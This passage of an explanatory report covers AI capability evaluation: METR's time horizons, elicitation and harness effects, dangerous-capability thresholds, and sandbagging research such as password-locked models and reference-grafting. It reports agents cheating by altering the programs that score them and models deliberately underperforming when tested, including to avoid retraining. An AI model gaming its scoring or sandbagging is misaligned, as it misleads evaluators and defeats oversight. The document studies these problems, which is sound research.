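Failed human attempts create an error in the other direction. If two experts finish a task in two hours and two others give up after six, the recorded length is two hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between experts would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

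The estimated rate of progress is much more stable than the horizons. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is because if every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would affect the doubling time more. For example, METR may have assigned stronger experts to the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

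Even exact times would be an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used which models solved each task to estimate its difficulty for models, then compared that with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with time over most of the range but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold. The models with horizons between two and 15 minutes are now old, so this affects the history of the trend more than its latest points. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to rule out another range, among longer tasks, where difficulty barely rises or rises steeply.

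Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a much weaker predictor of whether a model will succeed. It was a poor guide when METR tried the method on questions about videos.

### Why success falls with length

If a model can do a day's work, it isn't obvious why it can't do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests an answer. Suppose a long task is a chain of smaller ones and a single failure ruins the whole. If the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

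p = 2^(−t/h).

The 50% horizon h then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. In general, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

This model has only one parameter, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is log(0.8)/log(0.5) = 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is three hours and 52 minutes and the 99% horizon is about ten minutes.

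Ord worked with METR's first results, in which the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, reasonably close to Ord's figure of 0.32 given the noise. Later models are further from it, with a ratio of 0.18 for GPT-5 and about 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's standard curve. Part of the gap arises because failures on short tasks flatten that curve. On METR's fixed-slope curve, Claude Opus 4.6's ratio is about 0.19, which is still well below 0.32.

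Ratios below 0.32 suggest that the failure rate isn't constant. A Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machines wear out, allows it to change:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ).

When κ = 1, this is Ord's model. When κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. Fits to METR's data from early 2026 gave κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For METR's human experts, κ was about 0.37. Larger models had lower failure rates overall, but their rates did not fall more steeply as tasks got longer.

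A falling failure rate is good news for long tasks and bad news for high reliability. Take two agents with the same 50% horizon of 12 hours:

| | Constant failure rate (κ = 1) | Falling failure rate (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing a 24-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| 80% horizon | 3h 52m | 1h 49m |
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, as they did in METR's first results, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With κ = 0.6, the delay is about six years.

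These fits may mean that people are better than models at noticing and repairing their mistakes, so that an early error ruins the work less often. The data can't establish this, because METR's success rates come from comparing different tasks and don't record when each attempt went wrong. Ord points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate on every task, with a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is 2.6 hours. At twice that length, a single constant rate would predict a success rate of 25%, but the agent succeeds 36% of the time, because most of the remaining successes come from the easier tasks. The failure rate seems to fall over time even though it is constant on every task. Tasks of the same length do differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so this mixing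 probably explains some of the apparent fall in METR's data. The human curve is harder still to interpret because it also combines people of different ability.

An evaluator could test the idea directly by reading the record of each failed attempt and noting when the agent made the mistake that caused the failure. Success rates alone won't settle the question soon, because the Weibull curve did about as well as the standard one in METR's test on held-out tasks, and the two curves differ most at reliabilities that METR can't measure.

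### People as the yardstick

The experts who timed METR's tasks also fail at some of them. Ord estimates from METR's graph that they succeed on about 50% of tasks that take an hour and a half and a little over 20% of tasks that take 12 hours. By that estimate, GPT-5 already had a longer 50% horizon than the experts did.

One argument against using a fixed success rate is that, to replace a person, a model should only have to succeed as often as the person would. Requiring 80% on month-long tasks would hold models to a standard that people may not meet either. The alternative is to fit a curve of success rate against task length for the model and another for human experts, then find the length at which they cross. GPT-5 succeeded more often than the experts on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours, and less often on longer ones. At the crossing point, both succeeded a little over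 a third of the time.

The crossing point becomes meaningless when the two curves have nearly the same slope. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon was under five hours, the crossing point was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. It would have been 36 minutes if the experts had succeeded on half of the 16-hour tasks instead of the 22% that their curve implies. With that modest change in the human results, the model would no longer appear to beat people on tasks of any practical length, but only on short ones.

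The human results may well be that far off. METR's experts were contractors, and METR has doubted whether they had enough incentive to keep working on long tasks. They were also new to each project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and thinks that someone who already knew the code would be faster. A company considering a model for its own software would want a comparison with its own staff.

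A fixed percentage is also the right standard when a failure does the same harm whoever makes it. A hospital that can accept one error in a thousand needs a 99.9% success rate, even if its current staff fall short. Human success rates are more useful for judging whether a model would do the work better than the people now doing it.

### Successes that come from cheating

A measured horizon can also be too long because agents sometimes succeed by cheating, for example by changing the program that scores them. METR looks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores.

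What they decide can matter a great deal near the horizon. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 12-hour tasks, with four honest successes, two cheats and four honest failures, and its curve has a slope of 0.6:

| Treatment of the two cheats | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 60% | 23.6 hours |
| Leave out | 50% | 12 hours |
| Count as failures | 40% | 6.1 hours |

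Counting cheating attempts as failures is right when measuring reliability, since the user didn't get the work done, but it is less clearly right when measuring capability. An agent that changes the scoring program has not tried to do the task, and Harding and Sharadin would discard such an attempt, as they discard refusals. But agents may cheat mostly on tasks they can't do honestly, in which case discarding those attempts would overstate their capability.

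Closing the loophole and rerunning the task avoids the choice. METR did some of this when it revised the suite in January 2026. Most of the tasks it changed or removed had confusing instructions, were easy to cheat on or had scoring errors (METR, 2026).

### Running out of long tasks

The January revision also raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but this was soon too few. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Under the formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 should still solve 37% of 30-hour tasks, the longest in the suite. METR could therefore see where such a model starts to fail, but it had no tasks long enough to show where the model stops succeeding, so the data put little limit on how far the curve extends toward longer tasks.

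By June the suite could no longer put an upper bound on the capabilities of Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, and it solved some that no public model had solved before. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. Partly on this evidence, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

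METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The Information reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months (cited in Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

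If the 50% horizon is 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be ten hours with a slope of 1 and four hours with a slope of 0.6. The new task lengths also call for some caution because they are partly estimates, and expert estimates were the least accurate lengths in the old suite. Still, the steady growth of horizons is the best-supported result of METR's work, and the longer tasks have extended it beyond the old limit of 16 hours.

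In one of the open-ended tasks, however, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so it may have improved models more on tasks like those in the old suite than on work that needs judgement.

Naam (2026) also examines the difference between clean tasks and ordinary work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. OpenAI and Google have published data on the length of tasks that their models complete in the companies' own work. Naam found that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's.

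The comparison tests METR's measurements only indirectly, because the 80% horizons were extrapolated using a different index of model ability, and the companies' tasks and standards of success were different too. But the direction of the gap agrees with METR's own findings. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of letting a program check it, because code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. METR's horizons therefore measure progress on well-defined tasks better than they predict how long a job an employer can safely delegate. To find that out, an employer would have to time its own staff on its own work and decide what counts as a success before the model starts.

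## How much better setups raise a model's score

An employer that tests a model on tasks from its own business still has to choose a harness, a budget and a set of instructions, and each choice can change the score. Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance *elicitation*. The *elicitation gap* is how much higher the score would have been with further elicitation.

Nobody can measure the whole gap, because that would require trying every setup. If an evaluator gets 30% from a model and a colleague later gets 45% from the same model on the same tasks, the first evaluation had a gap of at least 15 points, and a third person might find more. Anyone estimating the gap also has to specify how much extra effort to allow, since a week spent on prompts will usually raise the score less than a year of further training.

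### What METR gained with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published experiments on how much such effort improved agents built from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It used 195 moderately easy tasks in 12 families. The agents answered difficult science questions, made rough numerical estimates, repaired faulty servers and built small web services to a specification. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

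METR first kept its simplest harness, which let the model run commands and Python code, and compared GPT-4 before and after OpenAI's *post-training*. This is the later stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. METR then kept the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and improved the harness in three steps:

1. It switched to OpenAI's chat format and built-in method for calling tools.
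2. It added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing the web and viewing images, and adjusted the prompt.
3. It had the model propose eight actions at every step and let a *reward model* choose one. The reward model was a copy of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

| Model | Harness | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training | Simplest | 5% (± 2) |
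| GPT-4, June 2023 | Simplest | 30% (± 6) |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | All tools and reward model | 38% (± 6) |

OpenAI's post-training added 26 points before rounding, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best harness. METR's own improvements added eight points, which was not statistically significant. Given the error margins, the gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points.

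METR concluded that evaluators should test a model for dangerous abilities only after training it to follow instructions and act as an agent. It also suggested, more tentatively, that once a developer has done this training competently, further work on the harness won't easily produce a dramatic improvement.

Both estimates could be wrong. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw version of GPT-4, and better prompts would probably have raised its 5% score and reduced the gain from post-training. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public service and left many obvious techniques untried. A harness can also lower a score. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest harness with the same model.

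### Deciding which failures count

METR also wrote guidelines for evaluators who want to know what a model could do with moderate extra effort but can't make all of that effort themselves. The evaluator improves the setup on a *development set* of tasks and then measures the model on a separate *test set*. If the two sets were the same, the evaluator could tailor the setup to the test tasks, and the score would not apply to other tasks.

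The guidelines sort failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | What defines it | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists and works on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | Fix it and rerun, repair it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but may cause problems on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and count what remains as failures |
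| Real | No obvious fix exists | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Count it as a failure |

The evaluator has to fix every spurious failure on the development set and then work on the remaining failures. This stage ends when the evaluator has dealt with all the major causes of failure, or has dealt with the five biggest and new ones keep appearing.

Suppose an agent has to build a small web service. It writes the code, submits it without running it and fails, with 400,000 of its 500,000 tokens unused. Under METR's guidelines, this failure is spurious. Someone who can't program could see the mistake, and a reminder to check the answer would help on almost any task. The evaluator adds the reminder and reruns the task, with three possible results:

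- The agent runs its code, notices a missing page, adds it and passes. The run counts as a success.
- The agent runs its code, sees an error and misreads the specification again. This is a real failure, and the evaluator has to leave it.
- The agent tests every line so thoroughly that it uses up its tokens. The reminder has turned a spurious failure into a tradeoff.

A run that ends in a spurious failure might have failed for a real reason anyway, so the choice between rerunning the task and counting the run as a success can change the score considerably. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 test runs, and the evaluator sorts its 60 failures into 30 spurious ones, 10 tradeoffs and 20 real ones. The guidelines allow the evaluator to rerun the 30 spurious failures and count the tradeoffs as failures, which gives a score of 55% if half the reruns succeed. They also allow the evaluator to count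 all the spurious failures and tradeoffs as successes, which gives a score of 80%.

METR included some checks on this discretion. A third party can read the records of the failed runs and confirm that the evaluator sorted them properly. Very uneven results, such as scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on one task, may mean that the task is ambiguous or a lucky guess can score well. A much higher score on the development set suggests that the evaluator has fitted the harness to those tasks. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation with them or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as it expected.

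The guidelines then add a safety margin for improvements that come after the evaluation. The developer might improve the model before the next round of tests, or someone might steal the model's weights and train it further. Suppose a developer decides that 50% on METR's tasks would be dangerous, and its model scores 38%. If later work added eight points, the model would stay below the threshold at 46%, but 16 points would take it to 54%. Both eight and 16 points are within METR's error margins for its own improvements.

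### When an evaluator can't set a limit

Latent capability is hardest to separate from reliable performance when a model reasons well but uses its tools badly. METR ran into this problem in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models to reason at length before answering. The model did poorly in METR's standard harness, but after METR made fairly small changes to the harness, the model scored about as well as the best public model of the time.

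METR reported that it could not confidently place an upper limit on the model's abilities, because the model's reasoning was strong, a little work on the harness had helped a great deal, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

Two evaluators could look at the same runs and disagree about whether poor use of tools is a spurious failure. One could call it spurious because a small amount of training might remove it, while the other could call it real because an agent that can't respond properly to its tools' output can't do the job. The debate over grammar tests led to a similar requirement, that anyone who excuses a failure should identify the interfering factor independently and show that the model succeeds without it. METR had shown this only for the failures that its new harness removed, so it was right to report the score as a lower limit and leave the upper limit open.

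### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, gives a more recent and much larger example. It puts a model in unfamiliar games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with a human baseline, so 60% doesn't mean the model finished 60% of the games.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results from two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses long conversations.

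| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The adapter raised the score by between 36 and 60 points without further training. METR's tentative 2024 conclusion that a well-trained model has little more to gain from its harness doesn't hold here. Extra spending can't explain the gain, because the adapter was cheaper at every level. More reasoning also lowered costs, since the model needed fewer actions to finish a game.

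OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already traced the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It could see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

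Harness differences can make one model look further ahead of another than it is. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

How much the harness adds depends on the model that uses it. It added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games and up to 60 to GPT-6 Astra's on the semi-private ones. Crediting 55 points of the difference to the new model and the other 37 to the harness is therefore only one possible division, and no single division is correct.

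### Does the harness reveal ability or supply it?

TNW argues that the harness supplied much of the score, and that an assembled system got 99.9% while the product on sale is a model. Its best evidence is that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness with maximum reasoning.

OpenAI takes the opposite view, that the standard harness understated its models' ability. It trains its models to keep their reasoning as they work, and its products run them that way. A harness that discards this reasoning after each step can lower a model's score even when the model has the ability being tested.

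According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that are available to every customer, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost. OpenAI's two settings meet these conditions. ARC Prize now publishes the results from both harnesses.

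Chollet's rule works well for a fair competition, but it doesn't show whether the ability comes from the model or the harness. A calculator isn't built for any particular arithmetic test, yet it does all the arithmetic for its user. A better check is to give the same harness to a weaker model. If the weaker model also does well, most of the performance probably comes from the harness.

OpenAI's settings seem to pass this check. Even with retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored only 38.3% at maximum reasoning effort, while GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% in the adapter at the same setting. The two models played different sets of games, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the settings don't solve the games by themselves. They let a model use what it has already worked out, which is much more in GPT-6 Astra's case.

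Harnesses with more tools are harder to judge. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes one that stores the game's history in a file and lets the model search it and run its own programs. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with 30.16% officially. The higher score covers 25 games, the same number as in the public set, so the two scores probably come from different games.

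Claude Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts during those games. The computer ran them, but the model had to decide what they should do. A harness that came with a finished puzzle-solving program would have supplied much more of the ability. Strands Agents reported results for only one model, so they don't show how a weaker model would do with the same tools.

If capability means what a model can do under stated conditions, GPT-6 Astra's two scores don't conflict, because they measure its capability with two kinds of memory. A software developer who plans to use OpenAI's settings should look at the adapter's score. Someone comparing models from several companies needs either a common harness or each company's best one, and should say which they used. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should use the strongest setup that an attacker could plausibly build, regardless of how much the model or the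 setup contributes to the result.

### What a claim of inability assumes

A high score shows that at least one setup works. A claim that a model can't do something dangerous also has to cover setups that nobody has tried. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what such a claim assumes. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, defines a capability evaluation as one that puts an upper limit on how high a model will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The evaluator has to:

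1. choose the measure of risk, such as the number of security holes a model inserts into a company's code each month;
2. build a test task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it;
3. find the model's best performance on the test task;
4. estimate from that performance the most harm the model could do in the real setting.

One of the two threats that the third step has to cover is a person who prompts, equips or retrains the model to do harm. The evaluator can hire a *red team*, people who play the attacker, and argue that they are at least as capable as real attackers. A hundred full-time contractors may well be more skilled than the likely number of terrorists working alone. But they can't represent everyone who might improve a model after its weights become public, or use methods that nobody has invented yet. Redwood Research therefore limits most of its argument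 to a fixed model in a fixed environment. The developer has to repeat the evaluation as methods improve, and this helps only if the developer can still control access to the model.

The other threat is that the model itself behaves more dangerously in use than it did in the test. Evaluators commonly look for this hidden ability by prompting a *helpful-only* version, which the developer has trained to comply with every request, or by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task.

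The argument from prompting assumes that the evaluator has listed the ways the model might underperform, that helpful-only training has removed most of them, and that the rest are unlikely. Refusals are a fairly easy case, because they appear on many tasks and training can correct them. A model may also imitate people, answering as a typical person would even when it has a better method, and this habit is harder to correct. Deliberate underperformance on a few important tasks is the hardest of the three to correct.

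The argument from fine-tuning also has three parts. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it must do so on the training tasks too. The training must then penalise the underperformance, and the penalty must be enough to remove it. Redwood Research describes how each part can fail:

- **Too few tasks.** Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and puts five in the training set and five in the test set. A model that underperforms on only one task may never do so during training. Its poor result on that task would then look like a lack of ability.
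- **Teachers who are worse than the model.** If people write the example solutions, training rewards the model for copying them. Agents often work differently from people. On one set of research engineering tasks, they checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did.
- **Rare underperformance.** If a model does its best on 199 of 200 training tasks and fails the other, its average falls by only half a point. Training then has little reason to change it. But if the risk depends on whether the model can do any one of the 200, that task may be the one that matters.

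Redwood Research concludes that how well elicitation works is a messy empirical question, and thinks developers can reasonably use simple approximations for now if they explain them clearly. That seems right, but it means a claim that a model can't do something is only as strong as the least certain of these assumptions. If the test task was poorly chosen, the claim is weak even when the model has failed many tests.

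### Anthropic's judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic had to make such a claim when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Its safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic defines the lower one in the system card, or release-time test report, for the preceding model, Claude Mythos 5.1. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. A model crosses the higher threshold if it could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

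Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the lower threshold, so it assumes that its recent models do and applies the matching safeguards. It judged that neither Mythos 5.1 nor Mythos 5.2 had crossed the higher threshold.

Much of the evidence on Mythos 5.2 came from expert teams who used the model on research scenarios. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, quotes the main results:

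- No report from any team scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
- Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model.
- The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it cited work that was only loosely relevant and overestimated how original its ideas were.

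The low feasibility scores are better evidence than a record of failures alone. If 16 independent attempts all fail, the success probability could still be as high as 17%. The top score of 3 out of 10 also shows that the graders thought even the best attempt was far from working. The model's weaknesses in judgement are a plausible reason, since a team would still need an expert to catch its mistakes.

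The other two results point towards more risk. They suggest that the model saves experts a great deal of time and that the saving has grown by almost 80% since Claude Opus 5.5. But both rest on people's estimates of what they or others could have done without the model, which may be wrong.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably had not crossed the threshold, but objects that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have shown that it had. Without that, each new model can score a little higher than the last and still count as below the threshold. He also doubts that these tests would give advance warning if someone found a way around the models' usual weaknesses and their abilities suddenly jumped.

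The teams also reported significant operational problems, some of which may have come from the product and its tools rather than the model. Under METR's guidelines, many such problems would count as spurious, and the evaluator would have to fix them. If Anthropic did not fix them, the feasibility scores may understate what a team with better software could achieve.

The tests of Mythos 5.1 had similar weaknesses. Refusals lowered the scores on several tests, so Anthropic took some results from an earlier, helpful-only version of the model. Using that version removes most refusals, as Redwood Research's argument requires, but it may also be less capable than the finished model. It also still refused or underperformed at times.

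In one automated test, Mythos 5.1 had a budget of a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at most. Human participants had two to three hours, and that much of a specialist's time would cost several hundred dollars. Giving the model more tokens and plotting its score against the budget would show whether the limit lowered its score.

Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold still seems more likely than not to be correct, mainly because the best results were so far from feasible. But the evidence better supports the claim that the model probably can't reach the threshold with the setups tried so far than the claim that it can't reach it at all. The judgement would need reviewing if someone built a better harness for this work.

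Safeguards make a mistake less harmful. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic had also restricted some research uses of Mythos 5.1 as a precaution, although it judged that model to be below the higher threshold.

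### Thresholds close to the estimate

A numerical threshold makes a judgement easier to check, but the estimate may fall too close to the threshold. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before release and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain. Mowshowitz recounts that a few days before the release, METR also estimated that AI was speeding up this research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

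Anthropic has a separate threshold for automated research. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed this threshold because it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and because the model was not close to replacing its research staff, especially the senior ones. If METR's factor measures the same kind of acceleration, its estimate of 1.9, which could be as high as 3, is weak evidence that the true figure is below 2. Anthropic's judgment would then rest mainly on the second reason. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as over this threshold.

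Thresholds can also change between evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons. Judgements of "not crossed" for two models are comparable only if both used the same definition of the threshold.

### Why misuse and deployment need different scores

An attacker who can try many times may need only one success, while a company may need many successes in a row. If a model completes a harmful task in 5% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of completing it at least once in 50 independent attempts. A model that completes a useful task in 95% of attempts has only an 8% chance of succeeding 50 times in a row.

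A rare success helps an attacker more if the attacker can recognise it. In a cyberattack, success is often obvious because the attacker gets into the system. Success is harder to recognise in a plan for a complicated research project, because a wrong plan can still look convincing. Suppose 1% of a model's plans would work, and a team with limited expertise accepts all of those but also a fifth of the rest. Only about 5% of the plans it accepts would work, and the team might have to spend months on each one to find out whether it does.

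The mistakes of Anthropic's models take expertise to catch, which matters because a rare good answer is less useful to people who can't tell it from the bad ones. This difficulty is less of a barrier to a well-resourced team, which can hire people to check the answers, and it would shrink if models became better at judging their own work. An evaluator should therefore measure both how often the model produces good answers and how well a realistic attacker can select them.

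The two decisions also call for different treatment of failures. METR's guidelines let an evaluator repair a spurious failure or count it as a success, which is sensible when the evaluator wants to know what an attacker might achieve after fixing the same problem. A customer gets no useful work from a run stopped by a bug or a refusal, so it should test the model in the harness it will use and count every such run as a failure. In the earlier example of 100 test runs, a risk evaluator could reasonably report 80%, while the customer should expect 40%.

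## Models that hide what they can do

A model can also score low because it deliberately underperforms on a test, which is called *sandbagging*. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut diesel cars' emissions during official tests but not on the road. A developer could train a model to sandbag in order to mislead an auditor. Sandbagging could also arise without anyone intending it, if a model learned that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to retraining or restrictions.

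More attempts can produce a success when a model fails by chance, and a better setup can help when the setup is poor. Neither may help if the model fails because it is being tested. Suppose a model solves a task 80% of the time in ordinary use but only once in 1,000 attempts when the prompt looks like a test. Three hundred test attempts would probably all fail, and the evaluator could then say with 95% confidence that the success probability is below 1%. That is true for prompts that look like tests, but the success probability in ordinary use is 80 times that limit. More test attempts would give a more precise estimate of the success probability on test-like prompts, but not in ordinary use.

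Item response theory doesn't solve the problem either. If a strong model answers as a weaker one would, it gets the weaker model's ability estimate, and its pattern of right and wrong answers looks normal.

### Locking an ability behind a password

To know how well a method recovers hidden ability, researchers have to know how much is hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid abilities themselves, in what they called password-locked models:

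1. Collect answers to the same kind of problem from a strong model and a much weaker one.
2. Train a copy of the strong model to give strong answers when the prompt contains a secret password and weak answers when it doesn't.
3. Measure the copy's accuracy with and without the password. The gap between the two is the hidden ability.
4. Apply an elicitation method that doesn't use the password, then measure the accuracy without the password again.

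Later studies report the share of the gap that a method recovers:

(accuracy after elicitation − locked accuracy)/(accuracy with password − locked accuracy).

If a model scores 25% when locked, 95% with the password and 81% after elicitation, the elicitation method has recovered 56 of the 70 points hidden by the lock, or 80%. The share can exceed 100% if the method also improves the model in other ways.

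Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt gets the model to show it, and that the capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know such a prompt. A reasonable prompt can tell the model to act as a professional translator, but it can't supply the ability itself, for example by including a French–English dictionary.

They locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: programming, competition mathematics, explaining faults in code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the tasks that required long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example, repeated many times, often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so nearly all of that improvement must have come from ability the model already had. MMLU took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains little information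 and is easy to memorise.

Training on problems from one subject area of a locked test also usually restored performance on the others, even when each area had its own password. Training on a subject that wasn't locked was much less effective.

Fine-tuning worked less well when the examples were poor. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but often remained far below their level with the password, however many examples they saw. This weakens the conclusions of tests such as Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude.

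Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to recognise good answers but no examples of them. In one version, they had the locked model answer 640 problems, trained it on the 64 best answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining faults, where the locked model was sometimes right. It worked less well on mathematics, because the locked model imitated a model that was very bad at mathematics and so produced few correct answers to reward. When they locked a model to produce random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

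### Fine-tuning, steering and noise

Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Le, Tan and Williams-King report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) that, in that comparison, prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on programming. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, failed on both.

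Le and colleagues argue that the failure came from the kind of steering. Their alternative, reference-grafting, sets a value instead of adding to it. They run the model on about 40 pairs of prompts, one that leads it to perform fully and one that leads it to underperform, and find the direction v along which the activations differ on average. They also record t, the average position along v when the model performs fully. On new questions, they replace each activation h with

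h − (h·v)v + t·v.

The middle term removes the activation's current position along v, and the last term sets that position to t. The researchers make this change at five layers, chosen by testing which changes best restore the model's normal predictions.

In one small Qwen model, the average position was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As Le and colleagues moved the position from the locked value to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low at first and then rose sharply around +31. Moving it to zero therefore recovered little accuracy, and a modest shift would also be too small.

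They tested 11 locked models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and measured the average recovery for each:

| Method | Lowest recovery | Highest recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-grafting | 94% | 101% |
| Fine-tuning | 90% | 103% |
| Setting the position to zero | 6% | 101% |
| Noise injection | 0% | 3% |
| Grafting along a random direction | 0% | 1% |

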